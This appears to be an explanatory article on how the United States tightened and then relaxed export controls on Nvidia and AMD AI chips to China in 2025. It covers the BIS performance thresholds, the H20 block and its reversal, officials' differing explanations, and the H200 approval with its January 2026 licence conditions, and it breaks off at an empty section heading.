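# US relaxation of AI chip export controls to China in 2025

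## Which AI chips could the United States sell to China before 2025?

In 2025 the United States tightened and then relaxed its limits on sales of artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China. In April the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. It reversed that decision three months later, and in August it settled on terms requiring Nvidia and its competitor AMD to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the sales. In December President Trump approved sales of a far more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, with a 25% charge. Officials gave different reasons at different times, and it is still debatable whether the administration was accommodating a rival, trading a policy for money and concessions, or doing something else.

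Each of these decisions moved a line that the Biden administration had drawn in October 2022 and redrawn a year later.

### Licences and presumptions

An export licence is government permission that a seller needs before shipping a controlled product to a given country or buyer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses and decides on licence applications. An applicant's chances depend heavily on the review policy. Officials judge an application on its facts under case-by-case review, but under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless the applicant can persuade them to approve it.

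The first chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set a presumption of denial for most applications to ship advanced chips to China. Its chip controls began to take effect on 7 October 2022. The rule reserved case-by-case review for chipmaking items bound for plants in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or in certain friendly countries. In those cases, officials would weigh the level of the technology, the customer and the compliance plan.

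A presumption of denial is weaker than a ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS clarified in 2023 that it could still consider and approve individual applications. An administration could therefore allow sales of a controlled chip by granting licences, without rewriting the rule.

### The line of October 2022

In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified controlling chips by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and to track its own citizens. Earlier controls had mostly worked by naming buyers. The first Trump administration, for example, put a number of Chinese technology firms on the Entity List, a register of foreign buyers to whom sellers need a licence to ship listed goods. But BIS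 argued that China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry made it hard to tell which items the military would end up using. The new rule instead covered the whole country and sorted chips by performance.

The rule covered a chip only if it had both a processing speed of at least 4,800 on the scale that BIS used and links to other chips carrying at least 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed matters because a company training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, its flagship chip of 2020, scored about 5,000 and had links of 600 gigabytes a second, so the rule narrowly covered it. Its successor, the H100, was well above the thresholds.

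The controls applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid them by keeping a chip below one. It made the A800 by slowing the A100's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and gave the H800, its Chinese version of the H100, 400-gigabyte links too. It did not reduce the chips' speed at AI arithmetic. The H800 had the same score as the H100, about 15,800, which was more than three times the threshold, but Nvidia could still sell it in China without a licence. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

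### The line of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS said it had learned that chips outside the first rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped link speed as a test, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a legal summary on JD Supra. It kept processing speed, renamed total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a buyer could have matched a restricted chip by wiring together several small ones.

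For chips meant for data centres, the 2023 rule created two bands:

- **Licence required, with a presumption of denial for China:** TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Advance notice to BIS, which then had 25 days to review the sale:** TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

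A chip outside both bands needed neither step under this part of the rules.

The formula for the score is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions a second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers going in. The 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. A manufacturer's datasheet has usually done that doubling already, so in practice one multiplies the datasheet figure by the bit length. BIS gave its own example: a chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or with 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip gets different scores at different bit lengths, the highest counts. Only "dense" figures count too, which matters because Nvidia's headline numbers often assume a shortcut, called sparsity, that doubles them.

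From Nvidia's specifications the sums are short:

- H20: 148 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = 2,368
- H200: about 990 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = about 15,800

The H20's score is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Nvidia built it on the same silicon as the H100, with an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. The H20 therefore fell below both the notification and licensing bands, and its closeness to the two thresholds indicates that Nvidia designed it to avoid them. Nvidia announced it in November 2023 with two less powerful chips, the L20 and L2. AMD also had a compliant chip, the MI308.

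In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers to keep Chinese firms from getting chips or computing time through third countries. It kept the presumption that license applications for exports to China itself would be denied. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

### Weak for training, strong for inference

Both 2023 tests measured arithmetic performance but not memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its computing units. Nvidia gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100, at 4.0 terabytes a second compared with about 3.35.

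Training builds an AI model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. In training, a chip processes large batches of text at once and can use each number it fetches from memory many times, so the limit is usually arithmetic speed, where the H20 reaches about 15% of the H100's level. In inference, a language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and the chip has to read through the model's stored numbers again for each piece. An H20 can read a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times. Those rates cap how fast each chip can write for a single user and leave most of the H100's extra arithmetic capacity unused.

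The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once, because the chip can read the model from memory once for all of them. For a model stored in 16-bit numbers, the H20 reaches its computing limit at around 37 simultaneous requests and the H100 at nearly 300, according to a rough calculation from the same specifications. Long conversations favor the H20, because each user's accumulated text adds memory traffic.

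Still, there is little dispute that the H20 was very good at inference, or running trained models. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) called it "best in class" for running models efficiently at scale. They wrote for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that argued against selling stronger chips to China, so they had some reason to stress what the H20 could do. But the research firm Rhodium Group, in *Back to the Future*, also judged the chip ideal for inference, though ill-suited to training large models. It added that inference was arguably the more pressing bottleneck for China, which wanted to spread AI through its factories and logistics. BIS had written its rule with training in mind, and the rule still allowed the sale of a chip this good at inference.

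### The chips that recur

Seven chips recur in the decisions of 2025 and 2026. The B30A was a proposed chip from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200, with about half the computing power of the full B300. Its score and bandwidth below are estimates by Adamson and colleagues, and its memory size comes from press reports that Tom's Hardware relayed in *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market*. The RTX Pro 6000D was a weaker Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China. It used GDDR7, which is cheaper and slower than the stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the others. The MI325X is AMD's nearest counterpart to the H200. According to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, both chips, along with less advanced ones, moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026. The remaining figures follow the makers' specifications, and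 a dash means there is no firm number.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Status in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 | US licence needed from April 2025; US approval from August 2025; Chinese regulators then banned purchases |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 | Controlled since October 2022; case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 | US approval announced December 2025; case-by-case review from January 2026 |
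| Nvidia B30A (proposed) | about 30,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 | US refusal, late 2025 |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D | within the 2023 limits | GDDR7 | – | Chinese regulators banned purchases, September 2025 |
| AMD MI308 | within the 2023 limits | HBM | – | US licence needed from April 2025; US approval from August 2025 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 256 GB | 6.0 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

The H100 and H200 have the same score because they use the same processor; the H200 has more and faster memory. By the BIS formula, an H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as an H20, though *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) puts the gap at "almost 6x". The institute also describes the H200 as almost ten times over the export limit. This ratio is based on the 1,600 threshold for chips as dense as the H200; using 4,800 would give about three.

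Scores for single chips can also mislead because a buyer can wire weaker chips together into a larger cluster. The relevant measure is then performance per dollar. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese labs with H200s could match an American training cluster of B300s by spending about 50% more.

### A fixed line or a moving one

Before 2022, the United States followed what officials called a sliding scale. China could buy advanced technology as long as American firms stayed a couple of generations ahead, so the permitted level rose as American technology advanced. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, abandoned this approach three weeks before the first chip rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he counted advanced logic and memory chips among the foundational technologies in which the United States had to keep "as large of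 a lead as possible".

Rhodium Group analysts call the approach that followed "freeze-in-place". BIS set a performance threshold and either kept it or tightened it while American chips kept improving. Nvidia's best chip of 2020 scored just above the threshold of 4,800. The H100 scored 3.3 times the threshold, and the B300 of 2025, with twice the B30A's estimated score, was at more than 12 times. Supporters like this approach because the gap widens every year without a rule change.

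Once a Chinese company can make chips better than the frozen level, a freeze denies China little at that level and leaves the market to that company, in practice Huawei. By July 2025 Trump officials were making a similar argument. They wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on Nvidia's chips and software, and they expected a permanent freeze to build up Huawei instead. A sliding scale would let Nvidia keep selling chips slightly better than Huawei could offer.

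Rhodium Group analysts raised two objections to loosening US controls whenever Chinese chips improve. Doing so gives Beijing another reason to fund better Chinese chips, since each advance also lets China buy better American ones. The argument for it also assumes that if a Huawei chip exists, China has an adequate supply, but Huawei could not make nearly enough to meet Chinese demand.

The old policy set its sliding limit relative to the most advanced American chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, proposed setting it just above what China can make for itself, as Tom's Hardware reported in *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Where that limit would fall depends on which specification is used. The Institute for Progress put the H200's processing power about 32% above that of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend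 910C, which implies a score of roughly 12,000 for the Huawei chip. The H20 had about a fifth of that processing power, so by that measure selling it gave China little it didn't already have. But the H20's memory bandwidth was 25% higher than the Huawei chip's, at 4.0 terabytes a second against 3.2.

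## Why was the H20 blocked in April 2025 and allowed again in July?

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to ship H20 chips to China. Officials gave one reason, that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors filed on 15 April. On 14 April they added that the requirement would apply "for the indefinite future". Three months later the administration promised to grant the licences, and officials explained the change by citing trade, Huawei and the chip's age.

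### The April notice

The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or some combination of the two. The 2023 rule had not restricted chips on either measure. The requirement also applied to exports to other countries under US arms embargoes, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or one of those countries.

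Supercomputers were a natural reason to give for the block, because US rules already restricted them. A single H20 fell below the chip thresholds, but a separate rule controls chips bound for a Chinese supercomputer, and enough H20s wired together make one. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), its chairman, John Moolenaar, later put the number needed at about 4,550. The Reuters story *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, carried by Fidelity, quoted a policy group's view that the Chinese internet company Tencent had "very likely" already broken the rule by installing H20s where it trained a large model. The evidence was indirect. Moolenaar, who repeated the charge, inferred the size of Tencent's cluster from the model it had trained.

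The administration imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence and takes effect without a published rule. Rhodium Group noted that the government had still not issued a supporting rule by late July. Outsiders therefore knew the terms mainly from what the companies told their investors. The method also made the block easy to reverse, since officials could approve applications without repealing a regulation.

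AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308. The company said in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that it would apply for licences but could not be sure of getting them, and that the control could cost it up to about $800 million in inventory and purchase commitments.

Pressure to block the H20 had been building since January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that alarmed US policymakers. Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, warned the administration about the chip that month. In February Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on it. Chinese technology firms expected a block and reportedly bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year. Most of these purchases were probably orders rather than completed sales, since Nvidia recorded only $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the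 quarter that ended on 27 April.

On the day of the notice, NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20. Two anonymous sources told NPR that officials had put the plan on hold after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club (Michigan Public, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, 2025). One of them said Nvidia had promised new investment in American data centres. Either the sources were mistaken or the White House changed its mind again almost immediately. The sources also said that officials had been preparing the controls for months and could have imposed them that week, which is relevant to the later claim that the block was a bargaining move.

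### What the block cost the companies

Nvidia's shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading when it disclosed the requirement, Fortune (2025) reported. The company's later results, which Nvidia (2025) published on 28 May, allow a fuller account of the damage:

- **Up to $5.5 billion:** the charge that Nvidia first expected, for H20 stock and purchase commitments.
- **$4.5 billion:** the charge that it finally booked.
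- **$2.5 billion:** H20 sales that it could not ship before the quarter ended on 27 April.
- **About $8 billion:** H20 sales missing from its forecast for the following quarter.

The first two figures are an estimate and a final count of the same loss. The other two are lost revenue, and they add up to the $10.5 billion in the headline *Nvidia’s CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion* (Sternlicht, 2025). Adding the charge to the lost revenue would count some chips twice, because Nvidia would have sold part of the stock it wrote off to the customers it lost.

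Nvidia could absorb this. Its revenue for the quarter still rose 69% on the year before, to $44.1 billion, though the charge cut its gross margin from 71.3% to 61.0%. It later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it release $180 million that it had set aside for losses. As it had estimated, AMD booked a charge of about $800 million in the second quarter, and it made an operating loss of $134 million (AMD, 2025).

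### Huang's campaign, April to July

Huang had been talking to Trump since the start of the term. They met at the White House on 31 January, when the government was looking into whether DeepSeek had got around export controls to obtain Nvidia's chips, according to Fortune (2025). Within days of the April notice, Huang was in Beijing, where he met Vice Premier He Lifeng and said Nvidia would adapt its products to comply with US rules, according to Chinese state media cited by Fortune.

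Huang publicly criticised the policy but not the president. On Nvidia's earnings call of 28 May, he criticised the H20 restriction, but when an analyst asked whether Trump would let the company ship a substitute to China, he said the president had a plan and a vision. "And I trust him," he said, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang decries US export curbs*. Huang and other technology executives argued that the limits kept American companies out of one of the world's largest markets and could push other countries towards Chinese AI, according to Kurtenbach (2025) in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*.

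Two of the officials who later defended the sales had previously spoken in favour of strict controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department issues the licences, told senators in January that China must stop "using our tools to compete with us". He also promised to be "very strong" on chip curbs. At a congressional hearing in June, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and a leading figure in the trade talks with China, was asked whether the administration planned to loosen chip controls. He replied that it had "done just the opposite" by restricting the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*.

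David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor who had become Trump's AI adviser, was more receptive to Huang. On 10 July Huang met Trump at the White House. OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China* excerpts a New York Times account of the meeting, based on two anonymous people familiar with it. According to that account, Huang told Trump that the world should run on American chips and that Washington was wrong to leave such a large market to Chinese companies. The newspaper also reported that Sacks attended and supported Huang, and that Trump had agreed by the end of the meeting.

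### A promise in July, licences in August

Four days later, on 14 July, Nvidia announced that it was filing applications to sell the H20 again and that the government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted". Officials had promised approval before they reviewed the applications. AMD said that its applications were also moving ahead at the Commerce Department.

The licences took longer than the announcement implied. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government began its review only in late July. Wccftech's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Meets President Trump Amidst Talks Of ‘Kill Switches’* reported that in early August Huang met Trump again and AMD's chief executive confirmed that her company still had no licences. Kress said on 27 August that some Chinese customers had received licences "over the past few weeks",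 but that Nvidia had not yet shipped anything under them. By then officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue.

Supply was also a constraint. S&P Global (2025) cited press reports that Nvidia had told Chinese customers it had few H20s and could not quickly make more, because its manufacturer, TSMC, lacked spare capacity after the April restrictions. Nvidia made no H20 sales to customers in China in the quarter that ended on 27 July. Kress thought sales of $2 billion to $5 billion were possible the next quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased, but she left them out of the forecast.

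### The officials' explanations

Bessent, Lutnick and Sacks gave interviews on 15 July, the day after Nvidia's announcement. Trump gave his own explanation at a press conference on 11 August. The table lists their reasons alongside the earlier ones.

| Date in 2025 | Speaker | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | Officials, to Nvidia | The chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
| June | Bessent, to Congress | The block showed that the administration was tightening controls; the H20 was "a very upper-end chip" |
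| 15 July | Bessent | Huawei and others already had an equivalent; the block had been "a negotiating chip" in the trade talks |
| 15 July | Lutnick | The H20 was only Nvidia's "fourth best"; selling it would keep Chinese developers on American technology; the decision was tied to a deal on rare-earth magnets |
| 15 July | Sacks | The H20 was "a heavily deprecated chip"; American firms should take market share from Huawei; the sales were part of the trade negotiation |
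| 11 August | Trump | The H20 was "obsolete" but "still has a market" |

Some of these positions are compatible. A chip can be old by American standards and still attractive in China, so Trump could call the H20 obsolete and still expect Chinese companies to buy it. Sacks could likewise say that the United States should hold back its best chips and still compete with Huawei using older ones, as *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports.

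Bessent's and Lutnick's positions are harder to reconcile. Bessent's test for granting a licence was whether China already had an equivalent chip, in which case selling the H20 would give it nothing new. Quartz quoted Lutnick as saying that the United States should "keep one step ahead of what they can build", so that Chinese developers would get "addicted" to American technology. A chip one step ahead fails Bessent's test. The two positions might be compatible if Chinese developers preferred Nvidia for its software even where the hardware was no better, but Bessent did not make that argument. He also set out his test after Nvidia had already received its assurance.

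Bessent also contradicted himself. In June he called the H20 a "very upper-end chip", but by mid-July he said Huawei had an equivalent. He had also denied in June that the administration was trading chips for rare earths, metals that China had restricted and American manufacturers needed for magnets. Asked again in July, he called the outcome "all part of a mosaic" in which each side had things the other wanted. Lutnick more directly linked the renewed sales to the magnet deal in an interview carried by Newsio (2025).

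Officials probably drew up the block as a security measure and later found it useful as a bargaining chip in the negotiations, or at least useful to describe as one. Rhodium Group noted that they first described it this way in July, and if NPR's sources were right, the controls had been in preparation for months before the trade conflict escalated in April. The block may still have been a bargaining chip from the start. Rhodium also pointed out that the letter to Nvidia went out on the day the United States raised its tariffs on China to 125%, shortly after China put export controls on seven rare earths.

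The timing also fits the lobbying explanation better than the trade one, though it doesn't rule out a delayed concession to Beijing. The Commerce Department had restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May. It lifted those restrictions on 2 July, after the trade talks in London, but left the H20 block in place. The promise to Nvidia came almost two weeks later, just after Huang's visit to the White House.

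If allowing H20 sales again was a trade concession, it broke with past practice, because Washington had generally kept national-security controls out of trade negotiations. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Export Compliance Daily that China had wanted for more than 40 years to make these controls negotiable. He also asked why US allies should restrict their own sales to China if Washington was prepared to trade its restrictions away.

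### Moolenaar's objection

Moolenaar had strongly supported the April block. On 18 July he wrote to Lutnick to argue against lifting it, and most of his letter disputed the claim that China already had an equivalent chip. He wrote that officials kept comparing the H20 with better American chips when they should have compared it with what Chinese companies could buy at home in useful quantities. He argued that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, especially in memory.

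He was right about memory but wrong about processing power, where Huawei's best chip was well ahead. His comparison is therefore the better guide for inference. For training, Bessent underrated Huawei's chip when he called the two equivalent.

The evidence on quantity supports Moolenaar more clearly. He cited an estimate by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. According to Rhodium Group, outside estimates reached 700,000 or more when they included chips whose core components Huawei had obtained from TSMC through front companies. Even that was far fewer than the 3.6 million Blackwell chips that the analysts said Nvidia had already shipped that year. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, had told NPR in April that China could not make enough chips for its own needs. If he was right, blocking the H20 would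 not simply have moved its buyers to Huawei, which had too few chips to sell them.

Moolenaar also feared that, with enough H20s, other Chinese developers would release their models for free, as DeepSeek had done with R1, and that these models would become the world's standard. The administration wanted the world to build on American chips, but Moolenaar replied that this would be a poor result if the models running on them were Chinese.

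He asked for a briefing by 8 August. His eight questions included whether the department would presume denial or decide case by case, how many H20s it expected to approve and for whom, what had changed since April, and how it would keep the chips from China's military. At an event on 22 July, he said controls should stop China's military "from leapfrogging ahead with U.S. hardware", according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025).

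The administration still argued, as its officials had on television, that China could build its own chips, that the H20 was well behind the American frontier, and that it was better for Chinese developers to use Nvidia than Huawei. It went ahead with the licences. On 25 August, Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick again to press his alternative to selling the "fourth best" chip, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). In July he had asked for a limit set slightly above what China could make for itself. He now also wanted the United States to hold China's total AI computing power to 10% of the American total. This addressed a weakness in his original proposal, since a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.

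Democrats focused more on how the decision was made. Krishnamoorthi called it "dangerously inconsistent" with what the administration had said earlier. Warren accused the administration of appeasing Huang and brought up the Mar-a-Lago dinner.

### Who made the decision

The companies' filings give the date and scope of the April requirement but attribute it only to the US government. Nvidia's July announcement is equally vague about who gave the assurance. Lutnick, Bessent and Sacks all defended the reversal on the record. Their statements show that they supported it once it was public, but not whether any of them initiated it.

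The claim that Trump made the decision in the Oval Office, at Huang's urging, comes from anonymous sources cited by the New York Times. It is plausible, given that Nvidia made its announcement four days later. "I don't think I changed his mind," Huang told reporters in Beijing on 16 July, adding that the matter had been up to the two governments and their trade talks, according to Newsday (2025). Huang had reasons to play down his role, since he had an interest in flattering Trump and Nvidia was still waiting for licences.

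Trump's own role is on record only from August, when he said, as Razdan reported, that he had personally negotiated with Huang the terms for Nvidia to sell the chip. Those terms set the government's share of the revenue, and the two men agreed on them after Nvidia had been promised licences.

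## How did the more powerful H200 come to be approved?

After promising licences for the H20, the administration had to decide which more powerful Nvidia chips, if any, to allow. On 11 August 2025, at the press conference where he called the H20 obsolete, Trump ruled out a deal on full-strength Blackwell chips but said he might accept a Blackwell that was "somewhat enhanced — in a negative way", meaning 30% to 50% weaker. By the end of the year he had refused the B30A, which roughly fitted that description, and approved the H200, an older chip that Nvidia had never weakened for China.

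### The case for and against the B30A

Nvidia's full B300 has eight stacks of memory and two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. According to press reports, the B30A would have four stacks and one die. Adamson and colleagues therefore expected it to deliver half the performance at about half the price. The lower price makes up for most of the lost performance if a buyer can wire many chips together. They estimated that a Chinese lab using B30As would pay only about 20% more than an American lab for an equally capable training cluster.

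They also estimated that, with a complete export ban and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. With B30A sales, the ratio would fall to about four if China bought roughly a quarter of Nvidia's output, in line with its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. A small quota of B30As would have had a much smaller effect.

Supporters of the sale argued, as officials had with the H20, that Nvidia should take customers who would otherwise go to Huawei. Adamson and colleagues replied, as critics of the H20 sales had, that Huawei had too few chips to serve those customers, and added that Beijing could reserve part of the market for Huawei whatever Washington did. They also warned that the B30A would need the same memory and factory capacity as Nvidia's best chips, so if capacity ran short, sales to China would leave fewer chips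 for American buyers. BIS later addressed this concern with a licence condition for the H200.

### Trump's advisers and the Busan meeting

Huang lobbied Trump in person, and Trump planned to raise Huang's request with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, according to The Decoder's *Trump advisers block plan to ease Nvidia chip exports to China* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The two presidents met on 30 October in Busan, South Korea, and agreed a trade truce.

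Trump decided not to bring up the chips after nearly all his top advisers opposed the sale, according to officials cited in the Journal's report, *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia's Push to Export AI Chips to China* (carried by Magzter). The officials said that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told him the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's data centres. Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, were also opposed. The officials also said that Washington was already preparing other concessions in exchange for rare-earth magnets.

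These officials are unnamed, but public statements fit their account. Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi had not discussed Blackwell sales. Asked a day later whether Nvidia intended to sell Blackwell chips in China, Huang replied, "I don't know. I hope so someday," Fortune (2025) reported. On 4 November the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the most advanced Blackwell was "not something we're interested in selling to China at this time", according to The Wire China.

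Leavitt's wording did not clearly cover a cut-down chip. Two days later The Information, a technology news site, reported that the White House had told other agencies it would not allow the B30A either. Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025), and Business Recorder's copy of the story (2025) adds that the company was modifying the chip. So Huang's access to Trump was not always enough to get a chip approved, at least when the cabinet was nearly united against it.

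### The announcement of 8 December 2025

On 21 November, Bloomberg reported that officials had begun early discussions about allowing sales of the H200 to China. Three days later, Lutnick said that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would make the final decision himself (Bloomberg, *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says*, 2025).

On 8 December, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the government would take 25%. He said the Commerce Department was still working out the details and would apply the same approach to AMD, Intel and other American chip companies. He excluded Blackwell and its upcoming successor, Rubin. He also said he had told Xi, who "responded positively", according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*.

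Trump did not say how many chips Nvidia could sell or what the conditions were, only that they would "allow for continued strong National Security". Nvidia said the Commerce Department would vet the customers, and called the decision a "thoughtful balance", as DW reported.

Officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling China Blackwells and selling it nothing, which they thought would help Huawei, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The H200 was a compromise on processing power, with only about half the B30A's estimated score, but its memory bandwidth is 20% higher than the B30A's. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire points out that the H200 also contains HBM3e, a type of memory that the United States bans for export to China as a separate product.

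In practice the H200 was weaker than the B30A for training but probably at least as good for many kinds of inference. The Institute for Progress estimated that using H200s added about 50% to the cost of a training cluster, compared with 20% for B30As. It also noted that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. American companies were buying Blackwells by then, but they still did much of their work on Hopper chips.

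The approval was also harder to justify with Lutnick's earlier argument. In July he had defended the H20 as only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* described the H200 as the company's second best.

Some analysts defended the decision. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, argued that Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips even if they were worse, citing China's September ban on Nvidia purchases. On this view, "the American ban had been achieving exactly what China wanted", because it kept Nvidia out of the market with no downside for Beijing. ITIF also noted that the United States was still keeping its best chips for itself.

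McGuire disputed the assumption that Huawei was catching up. He calculated that even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, it would produce about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Huawei had too few chips to meet Chinese companies' needs, so the H200 could still be valuable to them even if ITIF was right about what Beijing wanted. How valuable would depend on the number sold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, wrote that the important question was whether China received a few hundred thousand chips of this class or several million.

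### What the January rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into regulation with a rule issued on 13 January 2026, which took effect two days later. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. Companies still need a licence for every sale, and officials can still refuse. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year. It did not ask for public comment first, because the export-control statute exempts such rules from the usual procedure.

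A chip qualifies only if it is below both of these ceilings:

- **Total processing performance (TPP):** less than 21,000.
- **Total DRAM bandwidth:** less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. This counts all traffic between the chip and its memory, whether the memory is in the same package or mounted separately.

The H200, with a processing score of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, is well within both ceilings. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, is only just within them, which suggests that BIS set the processing ceiling with that chip in mind. The B30A would be within the bandwidth ceiling but exceed the processing ceiling, because its estimated score is about 30,000. The second ceiling limits memory bandwidth, which the 2023 rule did not.

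According to BIS's summary of the rule, a chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when the rule was published. This prevents Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just under the ceilings, which it did under the earlier limits. But the regulation itself omits the date and only requires the exporter to report how many units it has shipped to American customers and explain any changes to the chip's specifications since launch.

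### What an exporter has to certify

An application that lacks the required certifications, or a commitment to supply them before export, is again reviewed under a presumption of denial. Some of the certifications protect American buyers. The exporter must show that selling to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States for the H200 or any of its other advanced chips. It must also show that production for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

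That second requirement is hard to meet if read strictly. The Institute for Progress notes that TSMC makes Hoppers and Blackwells with the same manufacturing process, and that they compete for much of the same memory and packaging. If those are scarce, any new batch of H200s for China could displace some Blackwells. An exporter can easily meet the requirement by selling existing stock, but otherwise it has to make a case about what its suppliers would have produced instead.

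Every shipment must also go through a testing laboratory that is located and headquartered in the United States and has no financial stake in any party to the sale. The lab checks the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of links to other chips, and may test a sample from each batch. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time.

The remaining conditions concern who uses the chips once they are in China. Many large buyers run cloud services, which rent computing power to customers who never handle the hardware. The exporter therefore has to deal with remote users as well as the buyer:

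- **Forbidden uses and users:** The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, to weapons programmes or to companies on the Entity List. None of these may have remote access either.
- **Customer checks:** The buyer must describe its "know your customer" procedures, the steps by which it identifies and screens its own customers. The exporter passes this description to BIS.
- **Remote users:** The exporter must list the intended cloud customers who are located in, or whose parent company is based in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
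- **Trained models:** If the buyer runs a cloud service, it may not pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips, the numbers that make up the finished model, to a user the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.
- **Physical security:** The exporter must describe how the buyer will protect the site.

Even applying is expensive. Companies have to pay to collect all this information and take on a risk by certifying it, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

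### How the 50% cap works

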